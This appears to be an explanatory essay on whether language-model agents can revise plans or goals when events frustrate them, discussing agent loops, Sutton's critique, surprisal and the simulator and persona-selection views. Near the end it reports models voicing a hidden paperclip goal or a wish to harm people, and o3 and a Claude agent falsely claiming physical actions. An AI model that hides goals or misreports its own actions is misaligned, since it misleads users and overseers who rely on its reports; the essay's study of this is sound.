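# Can language models revise their goals when the world frustrates them?

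## What it means to revise a plan or a goal

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies now build agents by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser or a command line, giving it a task and letting it act over many steps with little supervision. People disagree about whether such an agent can change course when events go against it. Some critics hold that a language model makes no predictions about the world that events could contradict, so events can neither surprise nor correct it (the closed-world argument). Others hold that a model which seems to pursue a goal is only continuing a story based on the text so far (the plot-extension argument). These names are descriptive labels, not the critics' own terms. Defenders reply that current agents read the results of their actions, notice failures and try something else.

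Suppose a woman in Vancouver has a meeting in New York on Saturday, and tells an agent to book her on the Friday morning flight. The agent sends the booking request, and the airline's system replies that the flight is off. The agent could now do any of these things:

| Response | Example | Plan | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Send the same request again | Same | Same |
| Repair the plan | Book the Friday afternoon flight; keep the hotel and the taxi | Partly new | Same |
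| Plan afresh | Go by bus to Seattle and fly from there, with new bookings throughout | New | Same |
| Give up | Report the failure and stop | Dropped | Dropped |
| Adopt another goal | Arrange for her to join the meeting by video | New | Replaced |

The goal is a state of affairs (her being in New York by Saturday), and the plan is the set of steps meant to bring it about. The cancellation is a disturbance, meaning a change that the agent did not make and that will make the plan fail unless the agent responds. Repairing the plan and making a new one for the same goal are both plan revision. Giving up the goal, replacing it, and weakening it (for example, by settling for arriving halfway through the meeting) are all goal revision.

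Whether an agent has revised its plan or its goal depends on how one describes the goal. If the agent can't get a seat on a particular flight to New York, booking the afternoon flight replaces the goal if the goal was that seat, but only repairs the plan if the goal was to get to New York. One response rarely settles which description fits, so an observer has to put further obstacles in the way and see which outcome the agent keeps working toward. The agent might also stop and ask the woman it is booking for, and if she answers that video will do, it is she who has changed the goal.

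An agent's goal can also shift when no new information justifies the change, which is called goal drift. For example, an agent may start out comparing flights and end up collecting hotel offers because the pages it reads are full of them. When an agent *ought* to give up a goal is a separate question with its own literature.

### How the news reaches a model

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

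$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

In next-token prediction, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more such rounds. The context, written $x_1,\dots,x_t$, is the model's current input. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers set by training. Training first sets them so that the model gives high probability to each next token in a very large body of text, and later stages adjust them further. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and only the context changes.

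Engineers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in a second program that runs the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Applied to the flight example, the loop runs as follows.

1. The program assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the woman's request. The model has written none of this.
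2. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a request in a fixed format to book such a flight on such a date.
3. The program carries out the call. The airline's system writes the reply, and the program appends it to the prompt. This text is an observation, and the model has written none of it either.
4. The program sends the whole prompt, now longer, back to the model, which writes its next reasoning and its next call.
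5. When the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call, the loop stops. The message may report a booking or ask a question.

In symbols, let $h_t$ be the context after $t$ steps, $a$ the text that the model writes and $o$ the observation. Then

$$a_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t,\, a_{t+1},\, o_{t+1}),$$

and the environment supplies $o_{t+1}$. Both camps can find something here. The model does not draw the observation from its own distribution, so it is false of an agent that it only ever reads its own story. But its response to the observation is still a continuation of text under unchanged weights, and the critics are right about that much.

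Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the loop adds text without correcting what is already there. The plan to take the morning flight still appears above the notice of its cancellation. Even when the user switches to another folder, Codex appends a message about the new folder and leaves the old description in place. Codex also resends the whole history with every request, because the server keeps no record of the conversation between requests. The cancellation can therefore affect the next step only if it is somewhere in that history. When the history grows too long, the program replaces it with a shorter list of items. If that list omits the cancellation, it has no further influence unless the agent checks again.

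A plan can be an explicit piece of text that the model rewrites. Codex, for example, has a tool for updating its plan, which takes the plan as an argument. But rewriting a plan isn't the same as acting on it, so an evaluator who checks only the text will miss cases where the model's actions don't match it.

### Timers, thermostats and frogs

Engineers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop control. A heater on a timer that runs from six to eight every morning is open-loop, because the result, the room's temperature, doesn't affect when the heater runs. A thermostat is closed-loop, because it measures the temperature $y$, compares it with the set temperature $r$, and keeps the heater on while the error $e = r - y$ is above some small margin. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the heater for longer, while the timer keeps to its schedule. Adding a thermometer to the room with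 the timer would not close the loop unless its reading affected the heater.

A thermostat, however, can respond to cold in only one way, and if the boiler is broken it keeps sending the same signal. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), thought that this sort of failure separates mechanism from mind. Iron filings drawn to a magnet press against a card covering its poles and never pass around it, whereas Romeo climbs the wall between himself and Juliet. Air bubbles that rise into an upturned jar of water stay there, but a frog in the same jar explores, swims back down and gets out under the rim. James described this pattern as "the fixed end, the varying means" and took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as the criterion of mentality.

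Physiologists were already using the idea as an experimental test. They put acid on the knee of a headless frog, and the foot on that side wiped it off. Then they cut off the foot. In many frogs the stump moved uselessly, and after a pause the opposite foot wiped off the acid. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere trigger would not have moved the other leg, so the movement must have served a purpose. James reported their reasoning without endorsing it, but blocking the usual means and checking whether the result stays the same is a good method. Cancelling the flight blocks the agent's usual means in the same way. The criterion doesn't test for goal revision, though, because a frog that explored forever under a sealed lid would pass it.

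In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow tried to define purpose without appeal to minds. Their work began, Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, with a failed wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in some definite relation to another object or event, though they admitted that this was vague. A torpedo that seeks its target meets the definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement isn't directed towards any final condition.

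The account depends on negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls behaviour, and the resulting signals restrain whatever would overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour needs such signals at some time, but not necessarily during the act. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for new information about the frog to alter the strike. A cat chasing a mouse corrects its course as it runs, and also aims ahead at where the mouse will be. An agent that reads the timetable once and then sends a complete script of bookings is like the snake, while one that reads each reply before writing the next request is like the cat, at least in correcting as it goes.

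Feedback can also make things worse. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots, the correction may overshoot further in the other direction, and the swings grow until the machine misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to the tremor of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. Similarly, an agent that cancelled and rebooked a ticket every time the price changed would keep responding to feedback but never end up with a ticket.

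Taylor criticized the account early on and at length in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, while granting that it was original. The flight example shows one difficulty. The definition relies on signals from the goal, and a flight that no longer exists sends none. Instead, the system receives news about the goal in words, and has to connect those words to what it was doing. Unlike a torpedo, which never faces this problem, a language-model agent faces it at every step.

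### Four demands in one phrase

"The world frustrates the agent" can therefore demand four different things of a system.

1. The news arrives. The airline's reply enters the context.
2. Something in the system registers the mismatch, so that "cancelled" has a different effect from "confirmed".
3. Behaviour changes now. The next request differs from the one that a confirmation would have led to, because either the plan or the goal has changed.
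4. The system changes for later. Next month, in a fresh conversation, it does better because of what happened today.

Each of these can happen without the next. An agent may receive the reply and still book the taxi to the airport. It may write that the flight is off and then send the same request again. It may find her another flight but start next month exactly as it started this one, because its weights haven't changed. The fourth can even occur without the third, as when an agent fails today, its developers use the record of the failure in training, and the next version succeeds.

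The second demand is ambiguous, because what happened can fail to match either a goal or a forecast. A thermostat detects a mismatch with its goal but makes no forecasts. A system can therefore correct itself without being capable of surprise, so an argument that a language model cannot be surprised does not by itself show that nothing can correct it.

In several published disagreements, the two sides seem to be discussing different demands on this list. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel interviewed Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), who said that a language model will not be surprised by events and would have to make an adjustment to learn from them. Patel replied with the example of a model that drops a failing approach halfway through a maths problem. This is a weak example of the third demand, because the model's own reasoning prompts the change rather than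 an outside event. The adjustment Sutton had in mind seems to be the fourth demand, and Patel later summarised Sutton's position as a claim that such models cannot learn on the job, so they could both be right. Some of Sutton's wording also denies that models meet the third demand, which experiments can test.

In a similar debate on a forum, So8res's post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* defined wanting, "in the behaviorist sense", as reorienting toward a target whatever obstacle gets in the way. This is close to James's criterion, and So8res argued that systems that succeed at long tasks tend to want things in this sense. A commenter, Paul, objected that language-model agents already reorient in this way when someone prompts them to, and that nobody was disputing it. He asked whether the same target persists when the prompt changes. If a user asks for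 X and gets a route to X, then asks for Y and gets a route to Y, the user controls the target. None of the four demands covers where a goal comes from or how long it lasts, so an agent could meet all four on every task and have no goal of its own between tasks.

Some philosophical criticism is also about lasting change and the origin of goals. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) count a system as an agent only if its actions and goals always depend on three things: its accessible history (what it has individually learned and achieved), its repertoire of possible responses, and its environment. Its actions and goals must also reshape all three in turn. They concluded that the language models of the time did not meet this definition, but that adding memory and tools might make them agents. This objection would stand even if a model successfully rebooked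 a flight, and it gives no reason to expect the model to fail at that task.

### An unrelated "closed world"

The closed-world argument is easy to confuse with the closed-world *assumption* in logic, which Reiter (1977) defined in *On Closed World Data Bases* for programs that answer questions from a database. If the program cannot prove a positive fact, it takes the fact to be false. In symbols, whenever $DB \nvdash P(c)$, assume $\neg P(c)$. In Reiter's example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, whether it connects them remains unknown.

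The rule is convenient because it avoids the need to list every pair of cities without a direct flight, and these vastly outnumber the pairs with one. But Reiter warned in *On Reasoning by Default* that the rule presumes perfect knowledge of the domain. It can even produce contradictions. If the airline announces that one of two evening flights will leave, but not which one, the program can't prove that either will leave. It therefore concludes that neither will, which contradicts the announcement.

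None of this determines whether events can contradict a system's predictions. A database under the closed-world assumption can still be corrected. If someone deletes the entry for the Friday morning flight, the next query gets a different answer. But the assumption can mislead an agent. Suppose the search page lists ten flights out of thirty, all ten are full, and the agent takes the list as complete and tells the woman that she cannot get to New York. The agent noticed that the results didn't match what it expected and changed its behaviour, but it dropped a goal when it only needed another plan.

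## The argument that a language model cannot be surprised

In the September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton started from a view of what knowledge is. An agent acts, senses what follows and gets some reward, over and over, and its knowledge consists of claims about this stream, such as what will happen if it does a certain thing. It can check those claims against the stream and correct them. Language models, he thought, have nothing to check. He made the argument in pieces, and it comes to four premises:

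1. A language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. In particular, it has no prediction of what will come back in response to its own output.
2. When something unexpected happens, the model does not change.
3. Predicting tokens does not influence them, so next-token prediction is not a goal.
4. Without a goal, nothing counts as the right thing to say or do, so no feedback can show that the model got it wrong.

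He wants to build a system that learns from its own experience, and he concluded that a language model is the wrong starting point for one.

The premises bear on different ones of the four demands: that the news arrives, that something registers the mismatch, that behaviour changes now, and that the system changes for later.

| Premise | What it concerns | What it would rule out, if true |
|---|---|---|
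| The model predicts speech, not events | The training objective | Registering a mismatch with a forecast |
| Unexpected events do not change it | The deployed model's fixed weights, or its behaviour within one session, depending on what "change" means | Changing for later, or changing now |
| Predicting tokens is not a goal | The training objective | Registering a mismatch with a goal |
| There is no right thing to say | The training objective, and the feedback that a deployed model gets | Changing for the better, now or later |

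None of them denies that the news arrives.

### Two meanings of "change"

Patel first replied that you can ask a model what it expects the user to say next and get an answer. Sutton agreed that the model would answer well, but he denied that its answer was a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model would not be surprised if the user said something else, and would not adjust.

This is a demanding use of the word "prediction". A weather forecast in a newspaper is a prediction, and it can be wrong, but the newspaper doesn't adjust when it rains. In Sutton's usage, the forecast belongs to the forecaster, who does adjust. That may be a sensible way to talk about agents, but it makes the claim that models make no predictions depend partly on the claim that events don't change them. So the argument depends mostly on the second premise, which can be read in two ways.

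Patel took "change" to mean a change in what the model does next, and gave the example of a model abandoning its approach to a maths problem. Sutton repeated that models would make no changes based on what happens, but didn't say what was wrong with the example.

Sutton's statements from 2026 mostly point to the other reading, in which "change" means a change in the weights. In July, he and his former student Khurram Javed announced a company, Oak Lab (Nichols 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). In a podcast about the company, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interviewer suggested that current assistants do learn, since they store memories about her and pick things up in context. Sutton answered, "Their weights never change."

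Javed was more exact. He said that giving a model more context changes its state, and that the model has already learned to use a different state when it makes its next prediction, but that it can't go on learning. He therefore concedes that the news can affect behaviour within a session. He also accepted that the weights are sometimes updated after release, as when the company Cursor updates the model behind its code-completion tool with data from its users. He thought this inefficient because each update pools the data of thousands of people, whereas he wants to teach his own copy something specific.

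The premise, then, is true of nearly all deployed models if it is about their weights, but false as a general rule if it is about their behaviour within a session. The model computes its next action from a context $h_t$ that includes the airline's reply, so "cancelled" and "confirmed" will usually lead to different probabilities for what it does next. Experiments are needed to determine whether the difference is large enough and in the right direction.

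### How surprising is a cancellation?

Patel also asked whether next-token prediction is literally predicting what comes next. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, "not what the world will give them in response".

He is right about how an agent uses the model's output. But a language model gives a probability to whatever token comes next in the context, no matter who writes it. When the airline replies to the agent's booking request, the same formula gives a probability to each token of the reply. The agent loop doesn't use these probabilities, but an engineer can compute them.

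From them one gets a standard measure of surprise. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) defines the surprisal of a token as the negative logarithm of its probability given the tokens before it:

$$s(x_{t+1}) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token that was certain to appear has a surprisal of zero. Surprisal is a technical term, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) warns against reading a human feeling into it.

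Suppose that each word is one token and that, after the booking request, the model gives "confirmed" a probability of 0.90, "pending" 0.08 and "cancelled" 0.02. The surprisals are then about 0.15, 3.6 and 5.6 bits. So the model does have expectations about the airline's reply, and a cancellation goes against them.

Suppose instead that the airline confirms the flight and adds a booking reference of six characters, each drawn at random from 26 letters and 10 digits. Even the best possible predictor can assign each character a probability of only 1/36, which makes 5.2 bits per character and 31 bits for the reference. The routine confirmation is therefore more than five times as surprising as the cancellation, even though the agent only has to keep the reference.

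Real agents read a lot of text that no model could have predicted and that has no bearing on what they should do. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found identifiers, product names and random strings of this kind in the observations from its training runs.

What matters for action is what the surprise is *about*. A result of Levy's from 2008, which *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) recounts, helps to make this precise. Take a reader who has beliefs about the structure $T$ of a whole sentence, and let $w$ be the next word. The surprisal of $w$ equals the divergence between the reader's beliefs after and before it:

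$$-\log_2 P(w) = \sum_T P(T \mid w)\, \log_2 \frac{P(T \mid w)}{P(T)}$$

If every structure fixes its own words, observing $w$ eliminates the structures that don't contain it and multiplies the probability of the others by $1/P(w)$, so every surviving term contributes the same logarithm.

The equality holds for beliefs about everything, including the words themselves. An agent needs to know how far its beliefs shift about the few things its plan depends on, such as whether the Friday flight will leave. If the airline writes "cancelled" exactly when the flight is off, the probability that it is off rises from 0.02 to 1, a shift of $\log_2(1/0.02) \approx 5.6$ bits. All of the surprise in that word is about the flight, whereas the booking reference does not change the agent's belief about the flight.

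An agent also does not need to be surprised to have a reason to act. If the woman had mentioned a pilots' strike, the model might have given "cancelled" a probability of 0.9. The cancellation would then have a surprisal of only 0.15 bits, but she would still need another flight.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that surprise has an effect inside a model whose weights stay fixed. Its experiments found directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a token, that track how surprising the incoming token is. When the experimenters pushed the activations toward higher surprise, the model spread its probability over more possible next tokens, which shows that these directions causally affect its predictions. But becoming less certain of the next token is still very different from changing a plan, for example by booking another flight.

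Evidence on that further step is less favorable to the models. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when they find something useful that they had no reason to expect. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found a ready-made solution in 79 to 81% of runs but used it in only 37 to 50%. On AppWorld, where the tasks involve simulated apps, agents found documentation of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

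These figures contradict the claim that unexpected news never changes what a model does, but they fit the weaker claim that it often doesn't. We can't learn why from a count of unused solutions. An agent might not use such a command because it didn't take in what the command was for, or because its training had discouraged shortcuts that look like cheating.

### What agent training leaves out

A model assigns probabilities to the airline's replies, but those probabilities will be accurate only if it was trained on such replies or on similar text.

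In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict every token, so a transcript of a conversation trains it to predict both speakers. Some of the training text is closer to a record of events than to human talk. In a log of a computer session, the line after a command is what the computer printed, so predicting that line means predicting what happened, at least as far as the log shows. Sutton's contrast between what people say and what happens works better for things that text records badly, such as the wear in a robot's motors, which he mentioned in the podcast. It works less well for an agent that books flights, because most of what that agent deals with is text.

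In the later stages, the standard methods support Sutton. Training works by reducing a number, the loss, and engineers can exclude a token from the loss with a mask. For training on example conversations, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends masking everything but the assistant's own words, on the grounds that the model should learn to answer the user's question and not to predict it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the same rule for reinforcement learning with tools, where the results that a tool returns must contribute exactly zero. Lu and colleagues write the usual loss as

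$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $a_t$ its action, and $A_t$ a number derived from the reward, which is positive for actions to encourage and negative for actions to discourage. The observations occur only inside $h_t$, as something the model reads. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for foreseeing them.

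Engineers mask retrieved text during training because it works better. *Search-R1* (2025), which trained models to use a search engine, found that masking made training more stable and improved the results. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found the same with a small Llama model, whose average score on seven sets of questions was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without. The difference was modest, and there was none on two of the seven sets.

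These comparisons don't show that learning to predict observations harms an agent. Without the mask, the reward term $A_t$ weights the search engine's words, which the model did not choose, as well as the model's own. A successful attempt then makes the retrieved text more probable and a failed one makes it less probable, whether or not the text was a good description of what the search engine returns.

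Lu and colleagues kept the two things apart. They left the loss on actions as it was and added a second loss for predicting the next observation from the history and the action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)\big]$$

This is close to what Sutton asked for, because the model predicts how the world will respond and outcomes can correct the prediction, though only during training. With one common training algorithm, learning to make these predictions raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 70.0 to 77.9% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and from 60.6 to 68.6% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less, rising from 77.6 to 80.6% on ALFWorld and from 66.5 to 70.5% on WebShop. A stronger algorithm left less room for improvement on ALFWorld, where the larger model gained only one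 percentage point.

The random strings caused problems here too. The ordinary loss pulls on a token with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so it pulls hardest on the tokens the model least expected. Lu and colleagues improved the agents' performance by replacing it with a loss whose pull is $p(1-p)$, which nearly vanishes for very improbable tokens, and by no longer training on tokens the model already predicted with confidence.

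But the flight example shows a drawback of this remedy. "Cancelled", at $p = 0.02$, now pulls with a strength of 0.02, down from 0.98. A random character in a booking reference, at $p = 1/36$, pulls with a strength of 0.027. Probability alone can't separate the token that matters from the one that doesn't. Repetition might, since cancellations may follow a pattern that the model can learn, and random characters don't.

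Sutton therefore has a point about standard agent training, which doesn't teach a model to foresee the consequences of its actions beyond what it learned in the first stage. Patel grants in his later *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that language models are not specifically trained to model how their actions will affect the world. He adds that, according to researchers he has talked to, the most naive way of training a model on everything it observes doesn't work well.

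Such training can still teach a model to *respond* to an observation, because the model still reads the observation even though the mask means it doesn't have to predict it. If the agent earns more reward when it looks for another flight after reading "cancelled" than when it books the taxi anyway, training will make it more likely to look for another flight. Like a thermostat, the agent can respond to a change without having predicted it.

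### Whether a predictor has a goal

When Sutton said that language models have no goals, Patel answered that next-token prediction is one. Sutton replied that a model receives tokens and doesn't influence them by predicting them. Patel agreed that next-token prediction isn't a goal about the external world.

Sutton is right about the first stage of training. The text already exists, and its next word stays the same whatever the model guesses. Patel tried again in his later reflections, describing imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The model guesses a token and gets a reward according to how well it predicted the true one. This shows that the model has a standard to meet, but it doesn't answer Sutton's objection, because the guess still doesn't affect what comes next.

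The case is different for a model trained on the results of its own attempts. When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad, Sutton made his clearest concession of the interview, which was that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics and that people "in some way" give it that goal. He argued that this wouldn't carry over to the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions and can't compute them as it can in mathematics.

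By 2026 Sutton had extended the exception. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a speech in which he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, and criticised ordinary generative models for lacking the evaluation step. But he counted some systems as capable of "true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is a language model in an agent loop. On The Decoder's reading, Claude Code shares with the others a way to check its results, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

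If that is the criterion, the premise that there is no right thing to say doesn't hold for an agent whose environment shows whether it has succeeded. The woman's agent works in such an environment, since the airline either has or hasn't issued a ticket that gets her to New York by Saturday. She set the goal, but an agent can fail to reach a goal that somebody else gave it.

Sutton's account of correctness also shifted. In 2025 he said that language models have no ground truth. In the podcast with Sequoia Capital, he said that people make sure a model's knowledge is correct during the last stages of training and then freeze it. On this later account there is a right answer, but people set the standard, and the model stops improving against it when it is released. This claim is easier to defend, and it concerns lasting change rather than what a model can do within a task.

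### Language models as a special case of world models

In the interview, Sutton denied that language models have a world model, meaning something that would let them predict what will happen. In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) argues that they do have a very restricted one. Dubois was arguing against the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who wants to replace token prediction with systems that predict in an abstract internal representation, but the argument also applies to Sutton.

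Dubois defines a world model by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function $T$ that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. For a language model, let the states be all possible sequences of tokens, and let an action be the choice of one token $a$ from the vocabulary. The transition then appends the token to the sequence $s$, with certainty:

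$$T(s, a) = s \cdot a$$

Dubois concludes that language models are world models with tight constraints, because they fit the definition, and that researchers can loosen the constraints one at a time instead of starting over.

The paper concedes that language models have several limitations. A language model's states can only be token sequences. It acts one token at a time and has to infer the state again from the context at every step instead of storing it. It learns from raw text, not from records of states, actions and next states, which are far scarcer. Dubois estimates that there are around $10^9$ samples of such records, against $10^{13}$ tokens of text. LeCun's aim of planning in a closed loop with a model of what actions do is "beyond current LLMs".

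Dubois may concede even more by calling the transition function trivial, on the grounds that all the content is in how the model chooses tokens. The rule that appending a token gives a longer sequence is true whatever the airline does, so no event could contradict it. A program that typed at random would also satisfy the definition. The definition also excludes observations, because the sequence grows only by the model's own choices. If this were a language model's only world model, Sutton would be right that nothing could surprise it.

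A better candidate is the distribution that Lu and colleagues trained, $\pi_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$. It assigns a probability to each reply, given the history and the action, and a reply can prove it badly wrong. Every language model in an agent loop has such a distribution, though it may be a poor one, and standard agent training does little to improve it.

OthelloGPT is better evidence for Dubois's position than the definition is. The model was trained only on the moves of Othello games, yet researchers could read the whole board position from its activations with over 99% accuracy. So a model can learn to track a state of affairs that its training text doesn't describe. But Othello is a favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas an airline fills and cancels flights for reasons that no transcript of the booking contains.

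Sutton would not accept the label "language model". *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers a talk of July 2026 in which he said that calling a mere neural network a "model" misuses the word. He reserves it for a transition model that holds high-level knowledge of the world and can answer questions such as whether he would be happy in a certain job. Patel considers the dispute semantic, and thinks it matters more whether a model of human text helps a system start learning from what actually happens. A language model will also answer the question about the job, but by the standard Sutton set in the interview, its answer would count as a prediction only if the system could change when the job turned out differently.

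## The argument that a language model only continues a story

A proponent of the plot-extension argument can accept that a language model reads the airline's reply and that the word "cancelled" changes what it writes next, because the same thing happens in fiction. When a novelist cancels the heroine's flight, the heroine finds another way to New York, but this doesn't show that the novelist wanted to go there.

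In its strongest version, the argument has three steps:

1. Training makes a model good at continuing documents, including a great many in which somebody pursues a goal.
2. An agent's context is another such document. It introduces a character, usually a helpful assistant, and gives that character a task. The model writes what the character does next.
3. Whether the character persists, changes its plan or gives up therefore depends on which continuation the text makes likely. The model has no goal that could settle the matter.

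On this view, an agent could produce every response in the flight example, from resending the same request to arranging a video call. But the woman's arrival in New York would matter to the agent only as something mentioned in the text.

### The simulator and its characters

The best-known source of this picture is *Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay from before ChatGPT. It distinguishes the model, which is a simulator, from the characters in its text, which are simulacra, and compares the model to the laws of physics. When a student gets an exam question wrong, the mistake is the student's, even though the laws of physics governed every movement of the pen. Similarly, a character in a model's text can have a goal while the model has none. The model would just as readily write a character with the opposite goal, or put obstacles in this character's way if they suited the story.

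janus stated the idea as the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, pursuing it with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. So better prediction doesn't have to mean better agents. The people in the training text are often irrational, habitual or fickle, and if they tend to give up after a second setback, an accurate model will make its characters give up too.

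The essay's other main argument is that the model has no apparent reason to form preferences about the consequences of its text, because in the first stage of training it never produces text whose consequences come back to it. Sutton relied on the same fact when he said that predicting tokens doesn't influence them. But janus was describing models trained only on prediction, in contrast to reinforcement learning, and claimed that a prediction-trained model is a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that it does what its training rewarded.

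In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied the picture to chatbots. They compared a chatbot to an improvising performer who has no fixed part and narrows down the character as the scene goes on. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions is supposed to think of an object. It keeps its answers consistent with one another without choosing an object, and when the player gives up, it names one that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

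The same may be true of plans. If an agent has not written down what it will do when the morning flight is full, it may have no fallback yet, and rerunning the step could produce a different fallback. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a chatbot could easily fix the problem in the game by recording its object in a hidden monologue. Agents that write out their plans do something similar, which lets later steps read the commitment.

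They concluded that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". However, they were writing about the base model, which is the model before any reinforcement learning. They said it was unclear how such training would affect their account, and thought that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down.

### Recent defenders

The fullest recent defence of this argument is Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). It argues that a model learns many characters in the first stage of training, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users interact with something like a character in a story that the model generates.

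Some of the evidence that Marks and colleagues cite is behaviour that later training had no apparent reason to produce. When experimenters started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, it continued by describing the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Other experimenters trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that writing such code unprompted suggests a malicious character. When the request asks for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the same training no longer has this broad effect. They also cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the first stage of training made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

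This supports the second step of the argument, that the model writes a character. But Marks and colleagues don't conclude that the character can't respond to events. They describe programming assistants that search a codebase for what they need, and they treat this as goal-directed behaviour. They leave open whose goal this is. It might belong only to the Assistant, with the model as a neutral engine underneath, or the model might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them.

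It is hard to test whether a model has beliefs and desires of its own or only plays a character that has them. Berger and Dung (2026), in the draft paper *Mask or Mind?*, point out that an excellent role-player behaves, by definition, much like the agent it plays. Even evidence from inside the model may not help, they add, since a representation of a belief could be the model's belief or the character's. They also discuss the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal that a model that never drops a character may as well count as having the character's beliefs and desires, because calling its behaviour role-play does not help anyone predict it.

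The views can still lead to different expectations. Berger and Dung argue that if a model only plays characters, it should pursue a goal less robustly, because it may switch to a character that doesn't have the goal. How far it goes for the goal should also depend on the characters in its training text, few of whom do everything that would help them reach their goals. An agent that works around four obstacles and then drops the goal at the fifth would fit this, though an agent with a weak goal of its own might do the same.

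### Who writes the next line

A novelist writes both the heroine's decisions and the airline's announcements. An agent's model normally writes only the decisions. Suppose that on Friday the airline really has cancelled the morning flight. The same short log can then develop in two ways:

| Line | The model writes every line | The airline's system writes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Book the Friday morning flight | Book the Friday morning flight |
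| Reply | The flight is confirmed | The flight is cancelled |
| Next action | Book a taxi to the airport | Search for afternoon flights |

Let $h$ be the context, $a_1$ the request, $o$ the reply and $a_2$ the next action. If the model writes everything, the probability of a log is

$$p_\theta(a_1 \mid h)\; p_\theta(o \mid h, a_1)\; p_\theta(a_2 \mid h, a_1, o).$$

Now let $w$ be the state of the world, which includes whether the flight is leaving, and let $q$ be the distribution of the airline's actual replies. If the airline writes the reply, the probability becomes

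$$p_\theta(a_1 \mid h)\; q(o \mid w, a_1)\; p_\theta(a_2 \mid h, a_1, o).$$

The two formulas differ only in the middle factor, but $w$ doesn't appear in the first. A story generated by the first formula can still contain setbacks. If the model gives "cancelled" a probability of 0.02, about two logs in a hundred will contain a cancellation, and in those the character may go on to find another flight. This will happen equally often whether or not the plane is really leaving, so the character's change of plan isn't a response to the actual state of the flight.

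In the second formula, the state of the world affects the next action through the reply if the last factor gives different probabilities after "cancelled" and "confirmed". This factor is the same in both formulas. So the facts can help determine the agent's next action even though the model is continuing a text.

Models sometimes make up information that should come from the outside world. Marks and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and described mistakes it had made in copying a number from the screen by hand. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. At these points nothing outside the model shapes the story, even if the rest of the log is full of real replies. The invented line also stays in the context, where later steps can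 build on it.

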